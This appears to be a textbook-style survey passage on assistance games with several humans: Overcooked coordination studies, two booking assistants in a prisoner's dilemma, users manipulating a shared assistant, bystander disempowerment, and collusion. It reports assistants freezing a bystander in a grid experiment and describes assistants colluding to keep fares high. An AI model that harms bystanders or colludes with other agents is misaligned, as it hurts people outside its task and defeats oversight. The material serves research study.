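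Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared 20 points. The kitchens are small, so the cooks easily get in each other's way. One agent repeatedly computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. Other agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

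All these agents did well with partners like themselves and much worse with a simulated person, a network trained to imitate recordings of real players. The planner chose its moves as if its partner would move as efficiently as possible, but people move much more slowly. Some of the agents that had learned from each other acted on the assumption that everyone in a ring-shaped kitchen would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

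The planner improved when Carroll and colleagues gave it the exact model that controlled the simulated person. With a model trained on other recordings from the same kitchen, it got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse. A reactive agent trained by PPO with that same imperfect model did well. These results show that a planner can depend heavily on small details of its human model. They aren't a fair comparison of planning and learning, because the planner was too slow for three of the five kitchens and its human models had no randomness, which may have made loops more likely.

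In a study with 60 people, the PPO agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the agents trained with each other. It beat them in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. The study didn't include the planners.

Later work trained agents with a wider range of partners, but *Overcooked* agents trained this way can still miss what a person wants. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), one agent had practised with many partners, but all of them pursued the game's official score. When a person used only tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixed soups. The paper recommends training partners with different preferences, including ones that lower the score.

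*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead varied the conventions that training partners followed, such as which way to walk. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent, CoMeDi, was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045). This result is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from one kitchen. *CooT* (2025) aims for agents that adapt to a new partner from the current interaction alone. In assistance games, the tomato cook corresponds to an unfamiliar θ and the walking direction to an unfamiliar code, so an assistant has to prepare for both.

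### Two assistants with different users

With two users, good coordination between each user and their assistant may not be enough. Suppose two people want to fly to Portland, but their dates may change. Each has an assistant that knows their preferences perfectly and can hold either one cheap seat or several. Holding several leaves the assistant's own user 2 better off, because it keeps more dates open, but it raises the fare and leaves the other user 3 worse off. The first number in each cell of the table is the first user's result.

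| | Second assistant holds one | Second assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant holds one | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| First assistant holds several | 10, 5 | 7, 7 |

Each assistant can gain 2 for its user by holding several seats, whatever the other assistant does. Both therefore do so, and each user gets 7 instead of 8. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Two assistants that chose at random would average 7.5 for each user. Neither assistant has misjudged its user, so a better reward estimate wouldn't help.

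In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate two problems that arise when people delegate to AI agents: an agent may not act as its own user would want (a failure of *control*), and the agents may not work well together (a failure of *cooperation*). They prove that even with perfect control, a game with two agents and two actions each can have a single stable outcome that loses almost all of the welfare at stake. In larger games, this can happen even when the agents' interests are almost identical.

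Agents may also have to decide who gives way. In an example by Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 to their passenger and a beach road worth 2. If both take the same road, each passenger loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does best on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. Splitting up raises the total from 6 to 8, but the passenger on the beach road gets only 2. Taking turns would give each passenger an average of 4, if each car could rely on the other to take its turn.

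### One assistant with several users

Sharing one assistant removes the conflict between assistants, but users can still want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that learns from several people's behaviour and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person wants to maximise only their own reward, so they may have a reason to mislead the assistant.

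Suppose an assistant books one flight for two friends at the average of the departure times they request. One wants to leave at 10:00 and the other at 14:00, so honest answers lead to a noon flight. If the second friend asks for 18:00 instead, the average becomes 14:00, the time that friend wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can manipulate a common family of methods for learning from demonstrations in a similar way. They also give a fast algorithm for finding the best misleading demonstration, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent this manipulation.

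*Gibbard's theorem*, from the theory of voting, limits what a better rule could do. When people's preferences can take any form, a rule that gives each person a best choice regardless of what the others do must either allow only two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Other rules can work if preferences have a simple structure. For example, if three friends each have an ideal departure time and like other times less the further they are from it, the assistant can book the middle request, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues object that preferences in real tasks are often less regular.

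To discourage people from misleading the assistant, Fickinger and colleagues propose that it learn from choices that matter to the people making them. If the assistant learned departure times from flights the friends took separately, the second friend would have to fly at 18:00 to mislead it. Let β be the weight a person puts on the direct result of their own choice, compared with a weight of 1 on what the assistant does later. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if all rewards are whole numbers up to M, nobody has to take the others' behaviour into account once β is greater than M. When there is only one choice, this is because a person who makes a misleading choice loses at least β and gains at most M. Smaller weights also help. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote strategically falls from a third to a ninth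 when β rises from 0 to 1.

Even honest choices may reveal too little about people's preferences. Suppose one friend values a beach, a lake and a mountain holiday at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The lake has the highest total, 0.8, but neither friend would choose it alone. An assistant that sees only their favourites can't discover this compromise, so it has to find out how they rate the other options. Earlier the same year, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) had pointed out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that if people take turns controlling a robot so that it can learn their preferences, the robot serves whoever is in control and not the group.

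### People the assistant doesn't serve

An assistant also affects people who never chose to use it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure this effect using empowerment, a person's influence over what happens next. They say an assistant *disempowers* a bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would.

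In one study, researchers trained assistants to help a simulated user in small grids with movable boxes, where a bystander was pursuing their own goals. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. None of the assistants took the effect on the bystander into account. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, across 100 layouts per row.

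| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal-inferring assistants repeatedly froze the bystander when they could. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistants calculated the user's options as if the bystander moved at random, so they had less reason to stop it from moving. An assistant could also disempower the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user.

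The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because any loss of empowerment counts, however small, and an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance might cause a loss in about half of all layouts. The differences between assistants are better evidence. They suggest that an assistant's goal matters most when the assistant has a lot of power. The bystanders were simulated and didn't adapt, so the experiment can't show whether people would find ways around such an assistant.

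Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant focused on the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Someone has to decide how much reward a user should give up for bystanders, which is harder when there are many bystanders and the assistant knows little about them.

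### Whether better planning helps

Better planning can do harm, as the example of the two assistants holding seats shows. The more reliably each assistant finds the best action for its own user, the more certain the bad outcome becomes. An assistant that plans further ahead may also see more value in holding seats, rooms or appointments that other people need.

But worse planning does not solve the problem in general. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, perfectly capable agents reach the ideal outcome, while agents that fall only slightly short of their best responses can end up close to the worst one. In their experiments with randomly generated games, users' average welfare rose when agents responded better to one another, cooperated better, and were more closely aligned with each other and with their own users.

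A longer horizon can even solve the seat problem if the same two assistants meet repeatedly and can see what the other did. Suppose each holds one seat until the other holds several, then always holds several. Keeping to this arrangement is worth 8/(1 − γ) to each user, where γ is the discount factor, while an assistant that breaks it gets its user 10 + 7γ/(1 − γ). Keeping to it is better when γ is above 2/3, but a myopic assistant would always hold several.

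Foresight makes this arrangement possible, but doesn't ensure that the assistants will find it. If both expect the other to hold several seats forever, each still does best by doing the same. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning agents typically fail to reach tit-for-tat, a similar cooperative arrangement, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It studies contracts in which an outside party pays the agents according to their joint actions, aiming for the highest total welfare with the smallest payments. In the seat example, the airline could charge more than 2 for holding extra seats. Neither assistant would then hold them, so both users would get 8 and nobody would pay the charge. Such rules supply the commitment and institutions that an assistant with a single user doesn't need.

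The same ability to cooperate can hurt people outside the arrangement. If the two assistants were selling tickets, they could use similar threats to keep fares high, benefiting their own users at travellers' expense. Hammond and colleagues call this *collusion*, and treat it as a different kind of failure from miscoordination or conflict between agents with different goals. They also stress that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict when the users' interests differ.

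These risks are easy to miss when developers test an assistant alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that single-agent safety evaluations can't predict hazards such as collusion and cascading failures. In a test of one booking assistant with one user, holding several seats would score better because nobody in the test would have to pay the higher fare.
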